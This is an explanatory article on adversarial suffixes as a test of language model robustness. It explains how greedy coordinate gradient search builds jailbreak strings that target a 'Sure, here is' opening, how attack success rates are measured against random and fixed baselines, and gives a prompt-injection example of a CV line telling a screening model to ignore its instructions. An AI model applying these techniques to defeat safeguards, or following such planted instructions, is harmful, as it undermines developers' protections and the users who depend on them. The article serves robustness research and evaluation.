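# Adversarial suffixes as a baseline test of language model robustness

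## What an appended suffix is and how success is counted

An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a prompt to make a language model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. The string can be an ordinary sentence, but the best-known ones are runs of unrelated word fragments and punctuation. Researchers use these strings to test robustness, meaning how well a model keeps to its developer's rules when someone chooses the input to break them. A tester takes a set of requests that the model ought to decline, sends each one with and without the suffix, and counts how often the model complies. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an automatic search could find suffixes that worked against widely used chat models, and much of the later work builds on it.

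### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, before a language model processes it. The model then computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens so far. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same answer each time, but if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answer can vary.

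Zou and colleagues write the probability of the next token as $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the $n$ tokens already there. The probability of a whole phrase of $H$ tokens is then a product:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

If the model gives the three tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the phrase has a probability of 0.18, the product of the three. Each token's probability depends on the text before it, so extra text in the prompt can raise or lower all three. A suffix works only through this dependence and does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training.

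Perplexity uses the same probabilities to measure how improbable a text is under a model. It is the product above raised to the power $-1/H$, so the three tokens in the example have a perplexity of about 1.8, while a string whose tokens each had a probability of one in ten thousand would have a perplexity of 10,000. Ordinary prose has a lower perplexity than strings of unrelated tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes comparing models by their perplexity on the same text, with a lower score indicating a better predictor. Work on suffixes instead uses one model to compare texts, and treats a high score as a sign that a text is unusual.

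### The chat template and training to refuse

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens. The software joins the messages according to a chat template, a format that marks where each message begins and who wrote it. These formats vary, and *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives an example of two chat models that are built on the same base model but mark the user's message differently. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only the template's markers separate the developer's instructions from the user's text, since no part of the model's architecture keeps the two apart.

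A language model learns to refuse harmful requests in further training, after its initial training on internet text. The initial training produces a base model, which does not reliably follow instructions because internet text contains few instructions paired with answers. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual remedies of the time. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they steer it towards answers that human raters prefer, which can include polite refusals of harmful requests. Some developers have relied on example conversations alone, in one case adding only a few hundred demonstrations of safe behaviour to an existing training set.

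All of this training makes the opening words of a refusal much more probable than the opening words of an answer when a request is forbidden. An answer is still possible, and the attacker tries to make it likely again.

Suppose a shop has trained its customer assistant to decline requests for poetry, and a customer types "Write a short poem about a teapot." The model receives the shop's standing instructions (the system message), a marker for the user, the customer's sentence, and the marker that opens the reply. It declines. A tester then types the same sentence with a suffix after it, so that the sequence becomes:

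*system message and user marker* + "Write a short poem about a teapot." + **suffix** + *reply marker*

Only the part in bold is new. The request, the system message and the markers are unchanged. A tester who is searching for a suffix needs a specific target, usually a phrase that might begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is a short poem about a teapot".

The suffix therefore comes last in the user's message but not last in the sequence. Carlini and colleagues stress this restriction because some earlier attacks had assumed control over the text immediately before the model's output, which makes the attacker's job much easier. They also measured the effect of position using ARCA, a search method that could change up to 30 tokens to make the model produce toxic words. On a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to avoid harmful output, ARCA succeeded in 61% of cases when its tokens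 came after the question and in 2% when they came before it. On Vicuna, a LLaMA derivative fine-tuned to avoid such output, the figures were 8% and 6%.

### Fixed, random and searched suffixes

A fixed suffix is one written or chosen in advance, without any search against the model under test. A common example is an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here's". A random suffix consists of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and it shows how much of an effect comes merely from having odd text at the end of a prompt. A searched suffix comes from a program that repeatedly changes the string and keeps the changes that make the target phrase more probable. The standard method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced.

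A search can look for a suffix that works on one prompt or on many. A suffix made for the teapot request might do nothing for a request about the sea. A universal suffix works on many prompts, including ones that weren't used in the search, so testing for it requires holding some prompts back. Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix over 25 requests, then tried it on 100 others and reported the two success rates separately. The second rate is the evidence that the suffix is universal, because a suffix can work on the 25 requests used to find it and fail on all others. A universal suffix is also more useful to an attacker, who can reuse it without running a new search.

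The idea of searching for such inputs came from image recognition. About a decade before this work, researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make a neural network mislabel it. A pixel can become very slightly brighter, so a program can compute which direction of change helps the attack and move a little way in it. Text doesn't allow such small steps, since there is no token a hundredth of the way from "teapot" to "kettle". This is the real obstacle, rather than the number of possibilities. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ suffixes of twenty tokens, but a photograph has far more possible variants.

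In mid-2023, this difference still seemed to protect models from text attacks. Carlini and colleagues could easily make models that accept both images and text misbehave by altering the image, but the text attacks they tried mostly failed against Vicuna. They also built test cases in which they knew a working input existed, and the best available search methods still failed to find it. The failed text attacks were therefore little evidence that the model was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, and GCG confirmed this within the year.

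### What the attacker can see, and who the attacker is

GCG needs white-box access, which includes the model's weights and gradients. Gradients measure how a small change in the input would alter the result. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has this access. With black-box access, which is what most commercial chat services offer, a person can only send prompts and see what the model returns. Some of these services return token probabilities along with the text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access and uses "gray-box" for the range between the two.

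NIST says the main purpose of white-box tests is to examine the worst case, though they may look unrealistic for a company that keeps its weights secret. An attacker can also get around this secrecy by finding a suffix on an open model (the source model) and trying it on a closed one (the receiving model). If the suffix works there without further search, it has transferred.

In a jailbreak, the user writes the prompt to get forbidden output, but the attacker may also be a third party. In a prompt injection, as the term is used here, a third party plants text that the model will read while working for an honest user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the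 candidate for interview. The model may follow the hidden line because, according to the post, it only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Usage varies, and NIST calls some attacks by users themselves "direct prompt injection".

A user attacking a chatbot has no reason to hide a string of gibberish, but a third party who plants text in an email or document may need to. Other material also follows the planted text, so a string at its end is not at the end of the whole prompt. Hofer and colleagues tested prompt injection by placing tokens found by search on both sides of the attacker's instruction. The model worked as an agent with access to tools, and they counted a success only if it carried out the attacker's action. They confirmed this by checking, for example, whether an email had been sent. Most research on automatic attacks has been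 on jailbreaks, where researchers usually judge a piece of text instead.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the attack produces the unwanted behaviour. The judge of whether an output qualifies can be a simple rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. The choice of judge matters a good deal, and researchers dispute it. Studies also differ in what they count as success. Zou and colleagues required an exact string in one kind of test and accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request in the other. Carlini and colleagues looked for a chosen toxic word anywhere in the output. Attack success rates from such different tests are not comparable.

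Even with a settled judge, the rate can mislead, because models sometimes comply with forbidden requests when nobody is attacking them. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts and the model complies with 12. With the suffix added to the same 100 prompts, it complies with 40. The attack success rate is 40%, but the suffix has added only 28 percentage points:

$$40\% - 12\% = 28 \text{ points}$$

The change in success rate is the success rate with a suffix minus the rate without one. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) report it throughout *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, a study of 13 open models, because, they argue, the success rate alone does not show whether an attack is effective. ("Trigger" is their word for an adversarial suffix.) In their tests on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests assembled by Zou and colleagues, Koala-7B gave harmful responses to 32% of prompts without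 a suffix, Vicuna-7B to 8%, and Llama2-7B-Chat to none. A 40% success rate with a suffix would therefore be a gain of 8 percentage points on Koala and 40 on Llama2. The subtraction makes sense only when both rates come from the same prompts, because the rate without a suffix can vary widely between prompt sets. Vicuna's was 8% on AdvBench and 35% on another benchmark.

Meade and colleagues replace negative differences with zero. This is reasonable for measuring how much a suffix helps an attacker, but it hides cases where the suffix makes the model refuse more often. Those cases are worth seeing, especially for random suffixes.

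The 28-point rise is also a net figure. All 12 of the original successes may have remained while 28 refusals turned into answers, or 5 of the 12 may have become refusals while 33 other refusals became answers. Both give 40 out of 100, and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison can distinguish them.

The number of attempts per prompt also affects the success rate. When Zou and colleagues tested Google's PaLM-2, whose answers varied from run to run, they examined eight responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them showed the unwanted behaviour. If a model complied one time in ten, and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would produce at least one success 57% of the time ($1-0.9^8$). A tester who allows eight attempts with the suffix therefore has to allow eight without it, or part of the measured difference will come from the extra attempts rather than the suffix.

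## Fixed and random suffixes

Tests with fixed and random text are older than chat models, and the early ones counted wrong answers rather than broken rules.

### Distractor sentences in reading passages

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a run of words in the paragraph. They added a sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the question unchanged. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph is John Elway. The added sentence mentions the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl". With that sentence added, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

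A program built such sentences from the questions. It replaced names, numbers, nouns and adjectives with antonyms or similar words, made up an answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and the made-up answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that answered the original question. When Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which one model had failed, they found only one added sentence that a reader could take as an answer.

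This left up to five approved sentences per question. For AddOneSent, Jia and Liang picked one at random, without querying the model. For AddSent, they tried them all on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. They also ran two tests with ungrammatical ten-word strings. AddAny starts from random common words and repeatedly swaps words to lower the model's expected score, drawing replacements from common words and the words of the question. AddCommon does the same with common words only.

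The table gives the average results for four models. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Text added | How the testers chose it | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 76 |
| One sentence (AddOneSent) | At random from the approved sentences | 43 |
| One sentence (AddSent) | The most damaging of up to five | 31 |
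| Ten words (AddCommon) | By search over common words | 46 |
| Ten words (AddAny) | By search over common words and words from the question | 7 |

Most of the drop in score from the grammatical sentences required no knowledge of the model. A sentence picked at random lowered the average from 76 to 43, and choosing the worst of five lowered it another 12 points. The pattern held across all sixteen published models that Jia and Liang tested, which averaged about 47 under AddOneSent and 36 under AddSent. The results for the ten-word strings are harder to interpret because they include no score for ten common words drawn at random. Some of the fall to 46 under AddCommon may come from the search and some from simply adding ten words.

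Jia and Liang also tested people on the altered paragraphs. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent, but to 79.5 with AddSent. They argue that most of the larger drop occurs because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five results. People occasionally make mistakes whatever the text, so at least one of five answers will often be wrong. The errors support this explanation. When models failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with only 27.3% for people.

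### Tautologies

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) added tautologies to its test sentences. A tautology carries no information, so it is a less plausible source of confusion than a distractor sentence about a similar topic. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Adding a tautology to either sentence cannot change the right answer, since "$p$ and something always true" is equivalent to $p$.

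They tested six models, which averaged about 70% accuracy on ordinary problems from the same genres of text as the training data. Guessing would give 33%. Adding "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis lowered the average to 53%, and adding "and false is not true" lowered it to 47%. Adding five copies of "and true is true" to the end of the premise also lowered the average to 53%, so five copies did no more harm than one, although their position was also different.

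Naik and colleagues put a negation in the second tautology because they had noticed that words such as "not" often led a model to declare a contradiction, and they expected it to cause more errors of that kind. Instead, the additional errors were mostly cases where models wrongly chose "leaves it open". They prefer the explanation that the models relied on the proportion of words the two sentences shared, which any extra words reduced. They could easily have blamed the negation if they had not had the plain tautology for comparison.

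Both teams then tried to fix the weakness through training. Naik and colleagues trained one model on examples containing "and false is not true". Its accuracy with that phrase rose from 51% to 69%, but its accuracy with "green is not red" was 49%. Jia and Liang retrained a model on their distractor sentences, which raised its F1 on AddSent from 35 to 70. The retrained model's F1 was only 39 when they used new false answers and moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph. A model may therefore do well on a well-known fixed string only because its developer trained it on that string.

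### Asking for the opening words

GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure, here's". Zou and colleagues compared it with a fixed instruction to begin the reply that way. If the model follows the instruction, there is little reason to search for a string that has the same effect.

On 388 test requests, the instruction raised the success rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4, gains of about 15 and 20 requests. The rate on Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2 was zero with or without the instruction. Suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna models reached 34.3% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, but also scored zero on Claude 2.

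The result was very different on the open model Pythia-12B, where the fixed instruction succeeded nearly every time, as did the suffixes found by GCG. A tester who reported only GCG's high success rate would not have shown that the search helped.

The comparison on the GPT models is useful but not quite even. The GCG figures are for the better of two suffixes on each model, while there was only one fixed instruction. The fixed instruction is also just a few words long, compared with 20 tokens for a searched suffix. And it is a meaningful sentence, so measuring the effect of 20 meaningless tokens requires a random suffix.

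### Random tokens and repeated draws

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used random suffixes as a baseline for GCG in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mainly to study how robustness changes with model size. Most of their tests involve classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. These tasks have a definite right answer, which a few stray tokens rarely change. For example, a spam email is still spam with a handful of tokens on the end, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI points out in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an article on the project.

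Their procedure, RandomToken, works as follows:

1. Draw ten tokens from the model's vocabulary, each with equal probability, and append them to the text.
2. Run the model. If it now gives the wrong answer, stop and record a success for the attack.
3. Otherwise discard all ten tokens, draw ten new ones and try again, until the budget of attempts runs out.

Howe and colleagues count only examples that the model classified correctly beforehand, so every recorded failure appears after the suffix is added. In their one test with harmful requests, they keep only requests that the model had refused. This is enough to attribute failures to the suffix when the model is a classifier, because a classifier gives the same output each time it receives the same text. If the tester is using a chat model whose answers vary, they must also repeat the prompt without the suffix to see whether it sometimes fails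 anyway.

RandomToken had a budget of 1,280 draws. GCG, also with ten tokens, ran for ten iterations on three of the classification tasks and two iterations on the other three. Each GCG iteration tried 128 candidate suffixes, so in ten iterations it tried 1,280, the same number as RandomToken. The two attacks differed in how they chose those suffixes, and GCG used more computation because it also has to calculate gradients.

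A large budget makes a big difference to a random attack. Suppose that a random suffix has a 0.5% chance of making the model err on a particular prompt, and that draws are independent. The chance of at least one error in 100 draws is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{100}\approx 0.39,$$

or about 39%. With 1,280 draws it is 99.8%. A tester who tried one random string on each prompt would report a success rate near 0.5% and might call the model robust. Another tester with the same model and 100 draws would report 39%. Both would be right, but they would have measured different things: how often a typical piece of junk text causes an error, and how often a persistent attacker can find some piece of junk text that does.

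The average success rate per draw cannot simply be converted into the share of prompts on which at least one draw succeeds, or vice versa, because some prompts are more vulnerable than others. If each draw had a 1% chance of success on half of the prompts and no chance on the other half, a single draw would succeed 0.5% of the time on average. But 100 draws per prompt would succeed at least once on only about 32% of prompts, and no number of draws could raise that share above 50%. A tester who wants both rates has to record every draw, including those after the first success.

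Repeatedly drawing random suffixes is a form of search in which failures don't inform later draws. It is a good control for the number of attempts an attacker makes. A better control for the effect of odd text itself is one draw per prompt, or the average over many draws.

### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them ignore irrelevant text. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems. Its method, CatAttack, searches for whole phrases and needs no gradients. In each of up to 20 rounds per problem, GPT-4o suggested text to put before or after the problem, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the altered version, and a judge model compared the result with the correct answer.

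The search made DeepSeek V3 fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had previously solved. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, also gave a wrong answer on 114 of the 574 altered problems. Rajeev and colleagues checked R1's apparent failures by hand. Only 60% of these problems still meant the same as the original, and R1 was wrong on about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent failures were real.

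The researchers took three sentences that could follow any problem from the successful attacks: advice about saving 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175. They added these to 225 new problems. R1 got 1.5% of the problems wrong without any addition and 4.5% wrong with at least one of the three sentences. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rates were 2.8% and 8.0%.

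This threefold increase is the paper's main result, but it is weaker than it looks because three added sentences give a model three chances to fail. If R1 had a 1.5% chance of error on each run and the added sentences had no effect, three independent runs would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time ($1-0.985^3$). The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model, and both results are very close to the reported figures. This objection depends on 1.5% being the error rate for a single run, but the paper says only that the figure comes from ten runs per problem.

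The results for single sentences don't have this problem. On R1, the savings advice multiplied the error rate by 1.7 and the question about 175 doubled it. If the results are in the same order as the paper's list of sentences, the remark about cats left the error rate unchanged, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The error counts are also small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is between three and four.

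The question about 175 is also relevant to the problem, because it suggests an answer. In one of the paper's examples, R1 solved a geometry problem correctly in 2,346 tokens. With the question added, it used 16,420 tokens, ran into a contradiction and settled on 175, with the explanation that the problem seemed to point to that answer. Following a suggested answer is a different mistake from being distracted by an irrelevant remark about cats.

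Responses often became longer even when they stayed correct. The table shows how often a response to an altered problem exceeded a given multiple of the original response's length.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

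Longer answers cost more to produce, so an attacker could do some damage without causing any errors. But the length of a reasoning model's answer varies from run to run anyway. The results do not show how often a second run of the unaltered problem exceeds the same limits, so it is unclear how much of the extra length is due to the added sentences.

Later work has found larger effects with distractors that resemble the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali word problems that contained misleading extra information. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, and one small standard model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the question. The reasoning models also used about five times as many tokens as standard models, but this comparison does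 not measure how many tokens the distractors added.

Text of this kind can be ambiguous, and a sensible solver may decide that a number is there for a reason. In March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two percentage points on school arithmetic when the added clause was clearly irrelevant to the answer, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Clauses that might reasonably have entered the calculation caused much larger drops. Plainly irrelevant text seems to be a minor problem for these models on easy questions, and a test that mixes the two kinds of clause will overstate the problem.

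### Why the lengths should match

A searched suffix changes a prompt in two ways at once. It adds a certain amount of strange text, and it adds the particular tokens that the search selected. A random suffix of the same length makes only the first change, so it can divide the total effect into two parts:

$$S_{\text{searched}}-S_{\text{none}}=(S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{none}})+(S_{\text{searched}}-S_{\text{random}})$$

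Here $S$ is the success rate on the same set of prompts. In the earlier example, a suffix raised the number of successes from 12 to 40 out of 100. Suppose a search found that suffix. If random suffixes of equal length produce 20 successes on average, then 8 of the 28 added successes come from the extra text and 20 from the search. If random suffixes produce 38, only 2 come from the search. The effect of the extra text can also be negative, since extra text sometimes makes refusal more likely. Some defences use this effect by adding protective text of their own.

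*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) shows why random and searched strings have to be the same length. It compared the two on classifiers built from BERT-large, an older language model. The searched strings came from a related model, RoBERTa-large. Across six tasks, three random words succeeded 12% of the time on average, while three searched words succeeded 29% or 36% of the time, depending on the version of the search. But on a task about the sentiment of film reviews, five random words reached 33%, compared with 12% for three random words. That matched the better of the two results for three searched words, so comparing five random words with three searched ones on that task would have made searching look useless. The results varied a lot between trials, by around 20 points either way for both 33% figures, which is a good reason to average over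 many random strings instead of relying on one.

Lengthening a suffix can make an attack more or less successful. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes found by search into one, the success rate rose from 47.4% to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell from 29.1% to 24.2% on GPT-4, which more often failed to make sense of the longer input and asked for clarification. A tester therefore can't correct for a difference in length afterwards by assuming that longer strings are stronger.

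Length should be counted in tokens, because a random string and an English sentence with the same number of characters can contain very different numbers of tokens. The number of attempts should also match. If a search tries 1,280 candidates and keeps the best, a fair random control draws 1,280 strings, keeps the best by the same measure, and tests it on the same new prompts. Any remaining advantage for the searched suffix comes from how the search chooses its candidates.

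## How greedy coordinate gradient search finds a suffix

At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens that look likely to make the target phrase more probable, tests a random sample of them on the model, and keeps the one that works best. In 2023, Zou and colleagues took these ideas from earlier methods for fooling text classifiers and for finding out what language models know. They changed one detail, which made the search much more effective.

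### From single letters to whole prompts

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four subjects. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's label for a story from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

Finding such a letter by trial and error takes a long time. A story of 200 characters, written in an alphabet of 70, allows 13,800 single-character changes, and the attacker would have to run the classifier on each. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them at once. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1 and all the others are 0, so replacing "d" with "P" lowers one entry from 1 to 0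 and raises another from 0 to 1. Nobody can type half a "d", but the classifier's arithmetic also works on fractions. A program can therefore calculate how quickly the loss would change if each entry moved slightly. The loss is the number that a search tries to raise or lower, and in HotFlip it measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. If $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the rates of change for the two characters, the estimated effect of the swap is

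$$\text{change in loss}\approx g_{\text{new}}-g_{\text{old}}$$

These rates make up the gradient. Calculating them takes one forward pass, in which the model processes the text as usual, and one backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input.

To make several changes in a row, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions of the text after each change instead of only one. When allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters, it made the classifier choose a wrong subject with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of stories.

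Swapping whole words was much harder, because changing a word often changes the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only swaps that would probably preserve the meaning of a film review. Under this rule they fooled a word-based classifier on 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. An attack on a chat model doesn't need such a rule and can use any tokens because, as Zou and colleagues point out, no extra text ought to make a forbidden answer acceptable.

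Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same kind of estimate to find one string that works on any input. The attacker chooses a wrong answer in advance, and the search tries to lower a loss that measures how far the model is from giving that answer. The search starts with a repeated word such as "the" and adds it to the front or end of every text in a batch. It uses the gradient, averaged over the batch, to shortlist replacements for each position in the string. Then it works through the string from left to right, measures the real loss of the shortlisted versions on the batch, and keeps the few with the lowest loss at each position.

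Three unrelated words placed before positive film reviews reduced one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word reduced it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues added the word "nobody" to the start of each hypothesis. On pairs where the premise made the original hypothesis true, two models' accuracy fell from about 89% to below 1%, because they had learned to associate such words with contradiction from biased training data. A universal string can therefore expose a general bias in the model, whereas a string that works on one text may exploit a peculiarity of that text.

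Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an early language model that continues the text it receives. A good continuation of one sentence rarely fits another, so they could not use a single target phrase for all inputs. Instead, they used about thirty offensive sentences as targets and tried to make similar text more likely. Choosing a target is much simpler for a chat model because it answers its user, and nearly the same opening can suit every answer.

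The method closest to GCG comes from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which used it to find out what models trained to fill in missing words had already learned, not to attack them. To test whether such a model could judge film reviews, the researchers added several tokens and a blank after each review, then searched for tokens that led the model to fill the blank with a fitting word. RoBERTa judged 91.4% of test reviews correctly with the tokens from the search, and 85.2% with a phrase the researchers wrote. The successful tokens made no sense as a sentence, so strange text can also make a model more accurate.

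At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the string, uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for it, runs the model on each of them and keeps the best. It calculates the gradient on one batch of examples and tests the replacements on another, so a token is less likely to be chosen just because it suits a few examples. AutoPrompt can only improve the position it has picked, even if a much better swap is available elsewhere. Zou and colleagues changed this in GCG, which makes shortlists for every position and tests candidates from all of them in the same step.

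### The loss and the target phrase

GCG's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target phrase. If $x^{\star}$ stands for the $H$ tokens of that phrase, and $x_{1:n}$ for everything before it, including the suffix, then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

A phrase that the model is certain to produce has a loss of 0, and the loss grows as the phrase becomes less likely. The logarithm turns the product of the tokens' probabilities into a sum. A three-token phrase whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a loss of about 1.7. The middle token contributes 0.92 and the last 0.11. Reducing the loss also reduces the perplexity of the target phrase, but the suffix that achieves this usually has a very high perplexity itself.

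In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss of individual tokens during GCG searches and found that most of the difficulty lay in obtaining the first token of the target phrase. A model trained to refuse will rarely begin with "Sure", but once that word is in place, the rest of the phrase follows more easily.

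Zou and colleagues give two reasons against using a complete forbidden answer as the target. A request usually has many possible answers, and the model may be unlikely to produce the one the attacker wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, so it is of little use in a search for a universal suffix. An attacker who targets only an affirmative opening relies on the model to continue as it began. After "Sure, here is a short poem about a teapot", a poem is a more natural continuation than a refusal.

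The loss measures only how probable the target opening is. A search can make that opening very probable and still fail as an attack if the model writes it and then refuses. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such responses to GCG suffixes.

The target also repeats the request after "Sure", because a suffix could make that word likely without getting the model to fulfill the request. For example, a suffix that told the model to forget the poem and tell a joke would make "Sure" very likely, but the user would get a joke. A target that mentions a poem about a teapot rules this out. Carlini and colleagues had often needed only the first word in their attacks through images, where the attacker had much more freedom to adjust the input.

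### One step of the search

The search can start from any string of the right length, and Zou and colleagues use a row of exclamation marks in their examples. A step then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt, the suffix and the target phrase, and calculate the gradient of the loss for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradients, since these should lower the loss most.
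3. Make a batch of $B$ new suffixes. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every suffix in the batch and calculate the exact loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss, and begin the next step from it.

The method is called "greedy" because it keeps only the best suffix from each batch, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The suffix's length stays fixed throughout the search, for example at 20 tokens.

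Suppose that a hotel's assistant greets everyone in English, and a tester wants it to begin with "Bonjour". To keep the example small, the suffix has two tokens, at present "table seven", and "Bonjour" counts as one token. The model gives it a probability of 0.10, so the loss is 2.30. The batch contains three new suffixes, with invented figures:

| New suffix | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss | Probability of "Bonjour" |
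|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon seven" | 1.2 | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| "table salut" | 1.5 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| "café seven" | 1.8 | 1.90 | 0.15 |

GCG keeps "table salut", although the gradient ranked "Lyon seven" higher. HotFlip uses only the gradient estimates, so it would have chosen "Lyon seven", which makes "Bonjour" slightly less likely than before. If AutoPrompt had picked the first position for this step, it would have compared "Lyon" with "café" and ended the step with a loss of 1.90.

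The next step starts from the suffix "table salut" and calculates a new gradient, because each token's effect depends on the tokens around it. For example, "Lyon" did badly beside "seven" but might do well beside "salut".

A batch may contain no suffix better than the current one. Zou and colleagues' procedure still moves to the best suffix in the batch, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. The search can also get stuck in a loop, which *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes in searches for strings of two to five tokens. That study used GCG to find the texts that a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, rates highest and lowest.

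### Why the gradient only makes a shortlist

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing a token is a large one. GCG estimates the effect of a replacement by extending the slope in a straight line from one token to another. The estimate can be inaccurate because the loss may curve in between.

The model's internal representation of tokens makes this more precise. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in space. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the embeddings of the two tokens, the estimated change in loss is

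$$\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}\cdot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient at the old token. The estimate depends on both the direction and the length of the move. Xu and colleagues point out that a distant token can therefore outrank a closer one that lies in a better direction. Straight-line estimates also tend to get worse with distance, so some of the highest-ranked swaps may have the least reliable estimates.

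Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well GCG's ranking predicts which token replacements help. They used GCG to search for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a language model, Gemma 2 2B. For 50 features, they generated replacement tokens from GCG's shortlists and recorded the rank of each one that helped. The helpful replacements came almost evenly from all parts of the shortlist, though the largest improvements were more common near the top. The gradient also underestimated how useful many tokens were, mostly punctuation and formatting.

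Their task was different from making a model produce a phrase. Some features respond to only one token, which gives a search little information until it finds that token. The gradient may well be more informative in attacks on chat models. Still, the result suggests why GCG can choose at random from its shortlists without losing much, since the order within a shortlist carries little information.

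Chance also affects the result of a search. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG searches from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by about a fifth of the strongest activation they had recorded on ordinary text. Starting from model-written text gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Their searches tested only 32 candidates per step, and results might vary less with larger batches, but one failed search is weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

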